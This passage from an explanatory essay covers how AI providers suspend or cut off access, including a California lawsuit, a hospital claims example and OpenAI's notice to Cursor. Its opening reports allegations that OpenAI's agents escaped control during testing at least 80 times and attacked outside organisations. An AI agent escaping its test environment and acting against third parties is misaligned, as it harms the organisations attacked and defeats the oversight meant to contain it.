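No court has tested these allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified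 affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said every major AI lab had found the same problem.

That last reply is a good argument for rules that cover the whole industry, but it's a weaker defence to this suit, because if every lab knew that agents could escape from tests, an escape was easier to foresee.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the public. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how carefully it tested. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it can't argue that a deployer should have supervised them.

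A coalition of 15 other states has demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### Suspending one user or everyone

When a provider suspects misuse, it can cut off anything from one user to a whole model. Each wider step is more certain to stop the culprit and affects more people who did nothing wrong. In the claims case, if all 50 hospitals file as many claims as the hospital group does, the steps look like this:

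| What somebody suspends | What stops | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| One user | The fraudulent clerk's requests | Colleagues, who take over her list |
| One project | For example, all appeals | One office |
| One deployer | Everything the hospital group does with the agent | All its billing staff; 5,000 claims a week |
| The integrator | The software company's whole product | 50 hospitals; 250,000 claims a week |
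| The model | Every product that uses it | Everyone, as when Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in June 2026 |

Doing the work by hand instead is rarely realistic at short notice. If a clerk needs 10 minutes per claim, 5,000 claims take 833 hours, which is a week's full-time work for 21 clerks.

A rough calculation shows how wide a suspension should be. Suppose a signal suggests that someone at customer 31 is filing $100,000 of false claims a day, and the provider thinks there is a 30% chance that this is true. Each day of fraud it might prevent is therefore worth $30,000 on average. If an outage costs a hospital $5,000 a day in overtime and late payments, suspending customer 31 is clearly worthwhile. Suspending the software company costs 50 hospitals $250,000 a day, which would make sense only if the suspected fraud exceeded about $830,000 a day. (All these figures are invented.)

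The company that runs the model can make the cheaper choice only if the software company labels its requests with customer codes.

Another option is to suspend only one of the agent's abilities. The hospital group could let the agent continue drafting claims while a clerk submits them, which would stop false claims from going out automatically and preserve most of the time the agent saves. This works well when the agent is making mistakes but badly when the clerk is committing fraud, because she would submit the false claims herself.

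### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor, a tool for writing software, lets developers choose among models from several providers. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, 76 days away, and said this was the longest notice its contract provided for. It would give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

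OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI understandably didn't want to stay tied to a new owner, but it didn't accuse Cursor of breaking any rules, and its concerns were about what SpaceX might do later, so there was no case for an immediate cutoff.

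Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for his business. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor could manage without them because it already offered alternatives. One was Claude, and Anthropic said it would keep adding computing power for it in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). A software company that had built its only product on one OpenAI model would have had 76 days to rebuild it.

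Developers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor could pay OpenAI directly and enter their own API key, or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) warned that a personal key wouldn't work with several features, including autocomplete and background agents. But each developer using a personal key would have a separate account with OpenAI, so OpenAI could cut off one who broke its terms without affecting the others.

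The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the newer ones, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI mentioned stronger protections for how others use its models and their outputs, and technical progress by both companies, but gave no details.

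That outcome was good for developers who had waited but annoying for anyone who had spent October moving to another model. OpenAI should have explained what had changed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the new protections solved a safety problem or the two companies agreed on better commercial terms. The answer affects how seriously other integrators should take such a notice.

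### Notice, appeal and a fallback

The notice a deployer can reasonably expect depends on why the provider wants to stop. For an ordinary business decision, six months is a fair standard, because OpenAI already gives about that when it retires widely available models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 11 June that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. After that date, requests for GPT-5 return an error, because OpenAI doesn't redirect them to a newer model. Customized versions stop working on the same day, and the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input. A hospital group therefore needs the time to run tests and plan its budget as well as to change its software.

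If the provider suspects a breach of its rules but nobody is in danger, it should give the deployer a written reason and perhaps five working days to reply before it suspends anything. A hospital that has let 40 people share one login, for instance, can fix this within a week.

A deployer should be able to appeal to somebody who didn't make the original decision. Appeals need to be fast, because a hospital that loses $5,000 a day while suspended will have lost $150,000 if it wins after 30 days. A reasonable contract might promise a first review within one working day and a full answer within five. During the review, the provider should restore whatever is clearly unrelated to the suspicion and let the deployer export its logs, which it may need to prove its innocence.

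Small deployers can't negotiate such terms on their own. The software company could negotiate once for all 50 hospitals and pass the promises on in its contracts with them. It should also promise to forward any warning from the provider the same day, since the provider may not know the hospitals exist.

The deployer also has to prepare its own fallback. A second model is useful only if somebody has tested it in advance, because the claims agent's certificate covers one version of one model. The software company could run the substitute on the same 3,000 past claims each time either model changes. Buying the same model through a second cloud company protects against a dispute with the first, but not against the provider withdrawing the model everywhere. For urgent work, staff also need to practise working without the system.

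A provider is justified in suspending access immediately if serious harm is under way or about to happen and no narrower measure would stop it in time. This applies when a thief is using a stolen key to attack a hospital's network, but not when a billing agent picks the wrong codes, because the hospital can correct the claims later.

Suspending a system is hardest when people's safety depends on it. If someone takes over an ambulance service's account, the provider may have to cut off a tool that is ranking live emergency calls. The provider should phone the control room first so that dispatchers can take over the ranking, even if this gives the intruder another ten minutes of access.
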